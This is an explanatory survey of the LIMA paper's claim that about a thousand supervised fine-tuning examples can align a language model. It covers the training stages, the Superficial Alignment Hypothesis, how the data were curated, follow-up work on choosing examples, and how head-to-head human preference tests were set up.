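# Small supervised fine-tuning datasets for aligning language models, and how human preference comparisons measure the result

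## What the claim says and the terms needed to judge it

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, further trained a 65-billion-parameter language model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompt-response pairs, without reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters found its answers equivalent or preferable to those of GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Google's Bard in 58%, and OpenAI's DaVinci003 in 65%.

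LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment", is the name of both the paper and the model. Zhou and colleagues kept the same three rates when they published the work at NeurIPS 2023, a major machine-learning conference. Each rate adds ties to LIMA's wins.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word in a text, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. To turn such a model into a chat assistant, developers train it a second time on material that people have written or rated. By 2023, according to Zhou and colleagues, this material included instruction collections with millions of examples and human feedback from millions of interactions. A thousand examples, by contrast, are few enough for a small research group to write or select by hand. If the claim holds, most of what makes a good assistant is already in the model before the second training begins.

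### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

In pretraining, the first stage, the model reads an enormous amount of general text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "The capital of France is", for instance, it should give "Paris" a high probability. The result is a base model. To generate text, a program repeatedly picks a token and adds it to the text. Hsiao and Collins (2023), in *Try Bard and share your feedback*, explain that always taking the most probable word would make responses uncreative, so Google builds in some flexibility. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer one time and a poor one the next.

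A base model may know a lot and still be a bad assistant. Given "How do I cook an omelette?", it may continue with four more cooking questions, since many web pages are lists of questions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the objective of predicting the next token of a web page misaligned because it differs from the objective of following a user's instructions "helpfully and safely".

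Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the training on prompts paired with the responses the model should give. One pair might be the omelette question and a well-written recipe. The model still predicts tokens, but the loss, the number that training pushes down, *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines over the response tokens alone. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is the negative log-probability of the response given the prompt:

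loss = −log p(y | x) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose the response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. Their product is 0.1, so the loss is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3. If training raises the product to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.7. The formula has no term for bad responses, so SFT can only show the model what to imitate. To train it to decline certain requests, the dataset has to include examples of declining.

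Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds judgments of better and worse. The model writes two omelette recipes, say, and a rater marks the second as better because the first never mentions heat. Ouyang and colleagues used the method to build InstructGPT, OpenAI's first instruction-following version of GPT-3, in three steps. They began with SFT, on about 13,000 prompts for which a team of some 40 contractors had written demonstrations. They then had labelers rank the model's outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The usual way to do this is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the scores r of two responses into the chance that a person prefers the first:

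P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

A lead of one point gives response A a 73% chance of being preferred. In the third step, an algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model on about 31,000 further prompts so that its responses scored higher with the reward model. Developers normally subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the SFT version, because otherwise the model can produce odd text that the reward model scores highly but no person would want.

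Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. LIMA uses only the first of InstructGPT's three training steps, supervised fine-tuning, with about a thirteenth as many demonstrations.

### The five systems that LIMA faced

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, and compared the resulting model, LIMA, with five assistants whose responses they collected in April 2023. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) examined the same question using much newer base models, such as Olmo3 and SmolLM3. LIMA's preference rate against the GPT-4 of April 2023 therefore does not show how it would compare with a current assistant.

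Alpaca 65B is the model most similar to LIMA, since both use LLaMA 65B as their base model and neither had RLHF. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made the original *Alpaca* by starting from 175 human-written examples, prompting OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,000 more, and fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them, for a few hundred dollars in total. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA 65B on the same 52,000 examples to make Alpaca 65B.

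DaVinci003 is the same text-davinci-003, so the baselines include both the model that generated the training data and the model trained on it. According to Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*, OpenAI trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model built on human comparisons. Scale supplied the human feedback, so it was in a position to know this, but it also had a product to sell.

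It is less clear which model Bard used. When it opened to the public on 21 March 2023, it ran on what Hsiao and Collins called a lightweight version of LaMDA, an older Google model, and Google was using human feedback to improve it. Zhou and colleagues describe Bard as based on PaLM, a stronger model with 540 billion parameters in its full size. That is consistent with the dates, since SiliconANGLE's *Google upgrades Bard with technology from its cutting-edge PaLM language model* (2023) reported the upgrade on 31 March. But "technology from" PaLM is too vague to establish that the full-size model produced the answers.

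Zhou and colleagues say Claude has 52 billion parameters and was trained with reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The announcement they cite, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude* (2023), gives neither detail, so both rest on their word. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes the method. A model first criticises and revises its own answers to harmful prompts, and developers fine-tune it on the revisions. They then apply reinforcement learning, using human labels for helpfulness and AI labels, guided by a written list of principles, for harmlessness. LIMA's answers were equivalent or preferable to Claude's in 46% of cases.

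GPT-4 was generally considered the strongest of the five. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes next-token pretraining on public and licensed data, followed by RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, how it built the dataset and the training details, citing competition and safety.

These differences limit what each comparison can show. When LIMA does well against DaVinci003, the reason may be its thousand examples or its base model, LLaMA, because the two assistants differ in both base model and fine-tuning. Only the Alpaca comparison holds the base model fixed, but the two datasets still differ in size and in who wrote the responses, since people wrote nearly all of LIMA's and a machine wrote Alpaca's.

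### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis and its corollary

Zhou and colleagues propose the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis to explain their result. It states that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can continue a text in many formats, such as a forum quarrel, a news item, an exam paper or a patient answer to a question. On this view, alignment trains the model to produce the patient answer and leaves its underlying abilities as they were.

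They draw the corollary that if alignment is largely about style, one could tune a pretrained model sufficiently "with a rather small set of examples". The claim about style and its corollary are separate, though people often treat them as one idea, and evidence for one can have no bearing on the other.

The hypothesis had support before LIMA, most of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the company's training as a process that "unlocks" capabilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, which leaves limited room for teaching anything new. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* reported that when text-davinci-003 came out, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said it scored higher on human preference "without being fundamentally more capable" than the underlying model. OpenAI later found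 that the base GPT-4 and the version after RLHF did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. This last result is a measurement and the most useful of the three, although multiple-choice questions require little written reasoning and could miss gains that would show in long answers.

None of this supports the corollary. InstructGPT was trained on tens of thousands of prompts, and a model might need that many to learn a style reliably, even if it learns no new facts or skills.

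A small dataset may also contain enough examples to teach style but too few to teach skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports this pattern on mathematics and on questions that require linking several facts. Improvements in style and format levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning and overall task performance kept improving with more examples. If that is right, the corollary holds for format but not for reasoning. The result also counts against the hypothesis, because fine-tuning gave the models an ability they had not fully acquired in pretraining. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a minimal amount of SFT teaches the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. Its experiments used a single base model of about one billion parameters, and the extension to larger models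 is a conjecture.

Style and skill are hard to separate, though, because a change in style can make answers more accurate. In an example from *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), a base model tended to give a direct and sometimes wrong answer. When only its style was changed, so that it opened with words like "To find" and continued in numbered steps, it reached correct answers more consistently. Zhou and colleagues wrote many of their training responses to acknowledge the question before answering it. They saw that this consistent format generally helped, and guessed that it got the model started on reasoning step by step. A rise in accuracy after a small round of SFT may therefore come from a change of format rather than a new skill.

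The claim is hard to judge partly because of its wording. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, so supporters cite quite different kinds of evidence and critics can interpret the terms to suit their results. They restate the hypothesis in terms of how short a program can be and still adapt a pretrained model to a task.

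LIMA supports one of the two claims more strongly than the other. Its fine-tuning set has about 750,000 tokens, far too few to teach a model about travel, parenting, history and law. When LIMA answers competently on subjects its examples never covered, the knowledge must come from pretraining. This argument is strong, but it does not rule out that more fine-tuning would have added something, and a test of which answers people prefer is not designed to find that out.

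### Two meanings of "align" and two of "reliably"

Can a thousand examples reliably align a language model? The answer changes with the sense given to each of those two words.

Aligning a model can mean making it answer typical prompts as a helpful assistant would, or making it behave acceptably on every prompt, including those from people trying to get harmful output. The standard formula, that models should be helpful, honest and harmless, covers both senses. Ouyang and colleagues shared that goal, but acknowledged that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values in general. LIMA's headline rates concern the first sense. On a test of 300 prompts, a model that answered 299 well and gave dangerous instructions on the last would lose at most a third of a percentage point.

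Some comparisons exclude the second sense by design. OpenAI found that labelers preferred GPT-4's responses to GPT-3.5's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts, but it had first removed every prompt with disallowed or sensitive content. Success in the first sense can also make the second harder to achieve. OpenAI warned that a model trained to follow instructions may become easier to misuse, because it will also follow bad ones. In the post announcing how much people preferred its InstructGPT models, OpenAI also called them "far from fully aligned or fully safe". In a blind comparison, the 7-billion-parameter version of Alpaca won 90 times against text-davinci-003 and lost 89 times, yet Taori and colleagues judged it unfit for general use because they had not designed adequate safety measures. Vergara-Browne and colleagues write that a model is "adapted" to a task, rather than "aligned", to avoid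 confusion with the AI safety literature.

"Reliably" can describe the recipe or the model. A reliable recipe works again when someone else applies it to a different base model with a different set of 1,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues give a little evidence on this in a footnote. They could tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000. The 1,000-example figure may therefore hold only for large, strong base models.

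A reliable model behaves well each time someone prompts it. Zhou and colleagues concede that LIMA is less reliable than commercial products, since it often answers poorly when the random choice of tokens goes badly or when someone writes a prompt meant to trip it up. Reliability is separate from whether a training recipe works on different base models, because a recipe could work on every base model tried and still produce assistants that fail on one prompt in ten.

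## Choosing about a thousand examples and training on them

To reproduce LIMA, a team has to find a thousand good prompts and responses, run a short training job and decide when to stop it. Zhou and colleagues describe most of this in enough detail to copy, but some steps depended on their own taste and are harder to repeat.

### Where the thousand examples came from

They took 750 examples from public websites and 50 from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of language tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves.

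| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Share of all response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 117 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 119 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit's r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the LIMA team | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

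The last column is based on the number of examples multiplied by the average response length. By that count, wikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples but about half of the response text. Because SFT computes its loss on response tokens, how-to articles may well have influenced LIMA more than any other source. However, training cut texts off at 2,048 tokens, which shortened the longest articles.

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer communities on subjects from programming to cooking. Zhou and colleagues dropped five niche communities, divided the rest into 75 on science and technology and 99 on everything else, and sampled 200 questions from each group. Some communities are far larger than others, so the researchers sampled with a "temperature" of 3, which reduces the effect of size. In the usual form of this method, a community with 1,000 times as many questions as another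 is only ten times as likely to be sampled, because ten is the cube root of 1,000. Within each community, they took the highest-scoring questions and kept the top answer only if its score was at least 10.

Automatic filters then removed answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. They also stripped links and images but left lists and code blocks. The lower limit excludes every short answer, however good, and the ban on "I" and "my" excludes most anecdotes. The remaining answers are fairly long and impersonal, much like a chatbot's.

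For wikiHow, the team sampled one of 19 categories and then an article, used the title as the prompt and the body as the response, and changed the usual opening "This article..." to "The following answer...". Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so the team picked 150 stories and poems by hand from a forum where users complete each other's story premises. They also wrote 200 examples themselves, based on their own interests and those of their friends, and answered in one consistent tone. The training set also has 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content, paired with partial or full refusals. Throughout, the team tried to vary the prompts as much as possible while keeping the responses as uniform as possible.

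### Training, and deciding when to stop

Zhou and colleagues added a new end-of-turn marker after every prompt and response so that the model would learn where to stop. They trained on the thousand examples 15 times in batches of 32, which makes about 31 parameter updates per pass, or epoch, and about 470 in total. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, fell steadily from 0.00001 to 0.000001. They also used dropout, which switches off a random part of the model's internal signal during training and makes it harder for the model to memorise examples. Its rate rose from zero in the bottom layer to 30% in the top one.

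After so many passes over so few examples, a model may start to memorise them. The standard check for this is perplexity on examples that the model has not trained on. For a response of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))

If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 2.2, roughly as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better, and developers normally stop training when perplexity on fresh examples starts to rise.

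Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest held-out perplexity would have picked the wrong model for LIMA. As training went on, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, but so did the quality of the model's responses, as graded by GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models and with different mixtures of data, but they do not explain it. A likely reason is that perplexity measures how much probability the model assigns to one particular forum answer, and a good assistant might answer the same question in very different words.

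Zhou and colleagues chose the final model by hand. They read responses to 50 development prompts from checkpoints, or saved versions, between the fifth and tenth epochs, so LIMA had somewhere between 160 and 310 updates. Nobody can copy this step exactly. The people who wrote the training examples also wrote those 50 prompts, so the choice of checkpoint partly reflects their own idea of a good answer. A separate group of authors wrote most of the test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the two groups had significant contact beforehand and that some shared assumptions show in the data.

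### The ablations and the model that graded them

An ablation changes one ingredient of a recipe to find out what it contributes. Zhou and colleagues ran their ablations on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, starting with sets of 2,000 examples. They generated five responses to every test prompt and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade each response's helpfulness from 1 to 6.

A model trained on filtered Stack Exchange answers got clearly higher grades than one trained on wikiHow articles. The LIMA paper attributes this to the greater diversity of Stack Exchange, since every wikiHow prompt is a "how to" question. It acknowledges that the two sources may differ in other ways; for example, the wikiHow responses are more than three times as long. If the finding holds, it is odd that LIMA's own dataset draws half of its response text from wikiHow.

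Leaving out the quality and style filters for Stack Exchange lowered the grade by 0.5 points. This is the paper's best evidence that choosing examples carefully helps. But the filters also remove short answers and first-person answers, so the difference could come from better content, a more suitable tone, or longer answers.

Enlarging the filtered Stack Exchange set up to 16-fold left the model's grade flat. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" concludes that more examples do not help unless the prompts also become more diverse.

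How much this plateau means depends on what GPT-3.5 was grading. It was told to give a 4 to a relevant, complete and detailed answer that is somewhat repetitive, and a 5 to one that adds insight but is badly organised. To get a 6, an answer had to be easy to follow "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". None of the six levels mentions whether the answer is correct. A model that writes neat numbered answers with an error in every tenth could therefore get the same grade as one trained on 16 times as much data that writes equally neat answers with an error in every twentieth.

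The grades may therefore have plateaued because the presentation of the answers stopped improving. A model can probably learn the layout of a good forum answer from 2,000 examples, so more forum answers would do little to raise a grade that depends so much on layout. The lower half of the scale covers relevance and completeness, so a large gain in either should have raised the grade, but a gain in accuracy might not have.

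### Thirty dialogues and six structured answers

The thousand examples are all single exchanges, and LIMA handled longer conversations poorly. In six of ten test conversations, it failed to follow the prompt within three turns. Zhou and colleagues then wrote ten dialogues, edited another 20 from Stack Exchange comment threads, and trained a new model from the base LLaMA on all 1,030 examples. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent responses rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The new model was significantly better in seven of the ten conversations and tied in the other three.

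The researchers graded only ten conversations, and did so themselves, but the fall in the failure rate from 36% to 2% is too large to be due to chance. This result supports the idea that the base model already had the ability and needed only examples of the format.

There is less evidence on structured answers. In early experiments, LIMA often failed when a prompt specified the answer's structure, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with certain sections. Zhou and colleagues added six training examples with such constraints, including a product page with set headings. The model could then write a marketing plan with the requested sections, although no training example was a marketing plan. They tried only a few such prompts, and they show two before-and-after pairs but don't report how often the model succeeded.

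Both additions support the use of small datasets, because a handful of examples was enough to fix a whole type of failure. They also show that LIMA's thousand examples, despite the care that went into them, missed two very common uses of a chat assistant. Someone building a similar dataset would benefit from listing the formats that users will ask for and checking that each one appears, since the total number of examples doesn't reveal gaps.

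### Choosing by hand, by score or by length

Writing and selecting examples by hand is slow, and Zhou and colleagues say it takes significant mental effort and is hard to scale up. Other researchers have looked for rules that automatically pick good examples from a large collection. Most started from the 52,000 machine-written examples used to train Alpaca.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT to score every Alpaca example for accuracy from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 of 52,002 that scored at least 4.5. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these with the same training script used for Alpaca, and training time for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 80 minutes to 14. Their main judge was GPT-4 rather than human raters, and they tested on 730 prompts from four test sets. Language models used as judges tend to favour a response for its position, so they gave GPT-4 each pair of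 responses in both orders. AlpaGasus won a comparison only if it won both times, or won once and drew once.

On that measure AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on all four test sets, and it beat a model trained on 9,000 randomly chosen Alpaca examples. The second comparison matters more, because it holds the number of examples fixed. OpenAI models wrote the data, filtered it and judged the result, so they may all favor answers that people would not. A small human study, in which three people compared the 13-billion-parameter versions on 160 prompts, gives some reassurance. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. The models trained on all 52,000 examples still did slightly better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects.

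*AlpaGasus* also has a result that conflicts with LIMA's plateau: more good data helped, at least according to GPT-4. Chen and colleagues compared training on all 9,000 of their selected examples with training on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000. The full set did best on all four test sets, and it took about 6,000 examples to match the original Alpaca.

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, used a much cruder rule. They chose examples by response length alone, taking the 1,000 longest from Alpaca. They compared the resulting model with three others trained from the same base model: one on all of Alpaca, one on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT scored highest, and one on LIMA's thousand examples. The comparison used 1,030 prompts, including LIMA's 300 test prompts.

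| The 1,000 longest Alpaca responses against | Base model | Judge | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 72.4% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| The 1,000 highest-scored | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 67.7% | 16.5% | 15.8% |
| LIMA's 1,000 | Llama 2 7B | GPT-4 | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| LIMA's 1,000 | Llama 2 7B | PaLM 2 | 47.0% | 26.9% | 26.1% |
| LIMA's 1,000 | Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | 44.2% | 21.9% | 33.9% |
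| LIMA's 1,000 | Llama 2 13B | GPT-4 | 36.2% | 19.5% | 44.3% |

Selecting examples by length thus beat careful curation on two base models but lost to it on the third and largest. Human raters compared the longest-response model only with the model trained on all of Alpaca, not with one trained on LIMA's data. They were told to ignore length, and they preferred the longest-response model in 71% of 425 judgments.

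Raters' liking for long responses does not explain the rule's result against LIMA's data, because the two models wrote responses of similar length, 225 tokens on average against 212. The length gap was large against the other two datasets, and Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues closed it by preventing the competing models from stopping before 150 tokens. The model trained on the longest responses still won, but this test is weaker than it looks because a model forced to keep writing after it has finished will probably write something worse. In a fairer test on Mistral 7B, they equalised lengths by asking for more paragraphs or fewer words in the prompt, and got the same result.

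ChatGPT gave most of the 1,000 longest responses a score of 3.5, well below the cut-off in *AlpaGasus*. Selecting by length and selecting by score therefore yield almost entirely different examples, yet training on either set produces a better model than training on the full dataset. This makes it doubtful that small datasets work because of their "quality" as a grader scores it.

The same team also had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite each of the 1,000 longest responses, keeping the content but adjusting the level of detail and adding formatting such as bullet points. Models trained on the rewritten responses won about 60% of comparisons with models trained on LIMA's data and lost about 20%, averaged over the three base models. For Llama 2 13B, which had been losing with the original responses, the win rate rose from 36.2% to 58.8%. The prompts were the same, so the gain came from rewriting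 the responses. Some of it may come from added substance, since more detail also means more content, but much of it probably comes from presentation.

Part of the disagreement about quantity comes from counting examples whose lengths differ greatly. *Long Is More for Alignment* reports that the average training response has 51 tokens in Alpaca and 531 in LIMA, so Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about five times as much response text. If the 9,229 examples in *AlpaGasus* are a little longer than Alpaca's average, they contain about as much response text as LIMA's thousand. The *AlpaGasus* finding that 9,000 examples beat 3,000 may not contradict LIMA, because 3,000 such examples contain much less text than LIMA does.

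### What the training changes in the model

If a few hundred updates can turn a base model into an assistant, the change is presumably small. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, measured the change token by token. They had a chat model write a response, always taking its most probable token. At every position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the response up to that point, and checked how it ranked the chat model's token. They called a position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if it ranked it second or third, and shifted if it ranked it lower.

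Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens produced by Llama 2 7B's chat version were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. In three pairs of models of this size, shifted positions made up 5% to 7% of the total. These were mostly stylistic words such as "However", "Here" and "Thank", and words of refusal or caution such as "cannot" and "sorry". Facts usually fell on unshifted positions. For example, in an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" was already the base model's first choice. The differences were largest at the start of a response and shrank as it continued.

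This is the most direct evidence for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, but it is easy to overinterpret, because the base model predicts each token from everything the chat model has written so far. On its own, a base model might repeat the question, but it will continue with a sensible answer once the response begins "Thank you for asking! The". In a 200-token response, 6% is only 12 tokens, but those 12 may determine whether the text is an answer at all. For example, the analysis counts "cannot" as a stylistic token, though that word can determine whether the model refuses a dangerous request or fulfills it.

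Lin and colleagues then asked whether the training is needed at all. They put three carefully styled examples and some general instructions into the prompts of base models without fine-tuning. On their own test of 1,000 instructions, these models matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct, which had SFT, and Llama 2 70B Chat, which had both SFT and RLHF. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reach a similar view by measuring how much information it takes to get strong performance from a pretrained model. On some of their tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough.

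A language model is a stack of layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers for every token and passes it on. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined where in this stack SFT changes a model by comparing base models with their SFT versions, using Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. In the largest, with 32 billion parameters, the lists of numbers were almost the same before and after SFT up to layer 56, with a similarity above 0.98 out of 1. The similarity then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. The parameters also changed most near the top of the stack.

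The layers that change most may not be the ones that matter most. Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained OLMo 2 7B using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added parameters. The model solved 37.5% of a set of school mathematics problems when they trained only an upper-middle section, compared with 28% when they applied LoRA to all layers. It did badly when they trained only the top section. These results are for mathematics and may not apply to the style of a chat assistant. In a more direct test, they swapped blocks of layers between base and SFT models, but scores changed by only 0.001 to 0.003, which is too little to support a conclusion.

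Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, also found that a model's activations, the numbers passing between its layers, stay very similar after SFT. Chopra then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features of which only a few are active at a time. The active features differed significantly before and after SFT, and which ones changed depended on the task and the layer. A high similarity score therefore does not prove that SFT changed little.

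The chat models that Lin and colleagues studied, and the OLMo 2 models in the layer-wise analysis, had far more training than LIMA. If heavy training changes the predictions for so few tokens, a thousand examples probably change no more, but that is an inference. The best evidence on models trained on about a thousand examples comes from *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025). There too, parameters changed most in the upper layers, but better benchmark scores were associated with changes about 60% of the way up.

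### Whether the recipe repeats

Harada and colleagues trained 1,070 models, the broadest test of small-scale SFT so far. They took 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters, made for English, Chinese or Japanese, and fine-tuned each on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets in turn. They then tested most of the resulting models on 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, exams and instruction following.

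Some of their results favour small datasets. They also trained three of the base models on 20,000 examples, and the larger sets did not consistently improve accuracy. This agrees with LIMA's plateau and does not depend on a grader's preference for bullet points. However, 7-billion-parameter models may gain less from extra data than larger models do.

Training on a thousand examples from Alpaca, or from UltraChat, a large set of machine-written conversations, improved benchmark scores fairly consistently, while LIMA's own examples did not improve them substantially by comparison. A small dataset therefore seems to be enough, but careful hand selection brought no visible advantage in this test. However, LIMA aimed to produce responses that people like, and most of the benchmarks measure correct answers instead.

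Harada and colleagues found that datasets tended to produce larger gains when their text was already familiar to the base model, as measured by low perplexity before training. This predicted success better than the length of the examples or their similarity to the test. It does not contradict what Zhou and colleagues found about perplexity, since they measured it during training and on held-out answers. The result fits the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis quite well, because SFT seems to work best when the model can nearly do the task already. It also means that the best thousand examples for one base model may not be the best for another, and Harada and colleagues found that some models gained from almost every dataset while others barely gained from any.

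The results in *Long Is More for Alignment* also support this. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where an LLM judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, training on LIMA's thousand examples gave a win rate of 2.74% for Llama 2 7B, 5.64% for Llama 2 13B and 6.76% for Mistral 7B. Replacing them with the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses raised Llama 2 7B's rate only to 3.16%. The base model made much more difference than the choice between these two datasets, which fits LIMA's footnote that the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained more stably with at least 2,000 examples.

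It is less clear how much luck is involved. Zhou and colleagues report human preferences for a single 65-billion-parameter model, trained on one selection of examples, and mention no repeat with another selection or another random seed. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. A few other studies give an idea of its effect:

- In *Advantageous Parameter Expansion Training Makes Better Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper on a new fine-tuning method, ordinary instruction tuning of Llama 2 7B gave average scores of 42.8, 43.2 and 43.1 with three seeds.
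- *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports moderate variation in measures of cognitive bias across three seeds, and mildly less in MMLU scores. Some of the bias measures were near zero with one seed and much higher with another.
- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) used five seeds on language-understanding tasks. The variance in accuracy was 12.83 on COPA, a test of causal reasoning, and 0.07 on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same. That is a typical spread of about 3.6 points against 0.3, and the size of the training sets may be one reason for the difference.

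Changing the seed may hardly move an average over many questions, but it can change particular behaviours a lot. LIMA's 43% preference rate against GPT-4 is an average over 300 prompts, so another seed might not change it very much, though it could change LIMA's behaviour on a specific kind of prompt more. None of these studies measured human preference, however, and selecting a different thousand examples could matter more than changing the seed.

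Developers who publish their full recipes use far more than a thousand examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 prompts for supervised fine-tuning of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 866,138 for the smallest and largest models. For the stages that followed, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists about 378,000 examples for direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model, and 29,900 for reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

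For the successor, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using a mix of 100,000 examples only as a base for working out the proportions of its SFT data. Its developers added examples of calling software functions, following precise instructions and answering science questions, and replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses with responses from GPT-4.1. They also started this stage from a model already fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning, which significantly improved the result. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reused the instruction data unchanged for a model with a different architecture.

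These numbers are compatible with LIMA because the aims are different. The Olmo developers want one model that can use tools, solve mathematics problems and obey exact constraints, and they measure success on benchmarks for each. A thousand examples spread over all those skills would leave few for each. None of these recipes tests whether teaching the chat manner alone would require close to 900,000 examples, and the experiments with small datasets suggest it would not.

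## Setting up a head-to-head human comparison

A program can score the benchmarks in the Olmo recipes because they have right answers. LIMA's claim is mostly about answers that can't be scored this way, such as parenting advice or a holiday plan, so Zhou and colleagues used a head-to-head comparison. A rater sees one prompt and two models' responses and says which is better, or that neither is. The study compared LIMA with each of five assistants on 300 prompts, which gives 1,500 pairs of responses to judge.

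The result of such a test depends on many small decisions, which other teams at the time made differently. Ouyang and colleagues had already compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, and Taori and colleagues had compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) presented a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model that researchers from several universities had fine-tuned on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations. *QLoRA* (2023), a paper on fine-tuning with less memory, introduced Guanaco, a family of LLaMA models trained with SFT but no RLHF. It was trained on OASST1, a small collection of conversations by crowd workers.

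| Model tested | Test prompts | Raters | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | From OpenAI customers who were absent from the training data | About 40 screened contractors | Preference against a baseline, plus a score from 1 to 7 |
| Alpaca 7B | An existing set of everyday requests | The five student authors | Preference |
| Vicuna 13B | 80 questions by GPT-4 | GPT-4 | A score out of ten for each response |
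| Guanaco | The same 80 questions | Crowd workers, and separately GPT-4 | A score against ChatGPT; also a winner or a tie |
| LIMA | 230 by the paper's authors, 70 from Reddit | Crowd workers, and separately GPT-4 | A winner or neither |

### Choosing the prompts

LIMA's test set has 300 prompts. A second group on the LIMA team wrote 250 prompts, and 230 remained after the team removed some problematic ones. The other 70 are question titles from the Reddit forum AskReddit. Test prompts average about 30 tokens, so the comparison covers short, self-contained requests. It doesn't test how well a model summarises a long report or continues a conversation.

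The people who wrote training prompts for LIMA had some contact with those who wrote the test prompts. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 test prompts and found that 43 had a training example with a somewhat related format, such as a letter or a piece of advice. This probably gives LIMA a small advantage over assistants whose developers had never met the test writers. The commercial products may have an advantage of their own from training on millions of real user prompts.

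Ouyang and colleagues used real customer prompts and split them by customer, so no one's prompts appeared in both training and test data. Customers had written those prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which could put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the team repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. The results did not change significantly. LIMA's study has no second set of prompts chosen to suit the opposing model.

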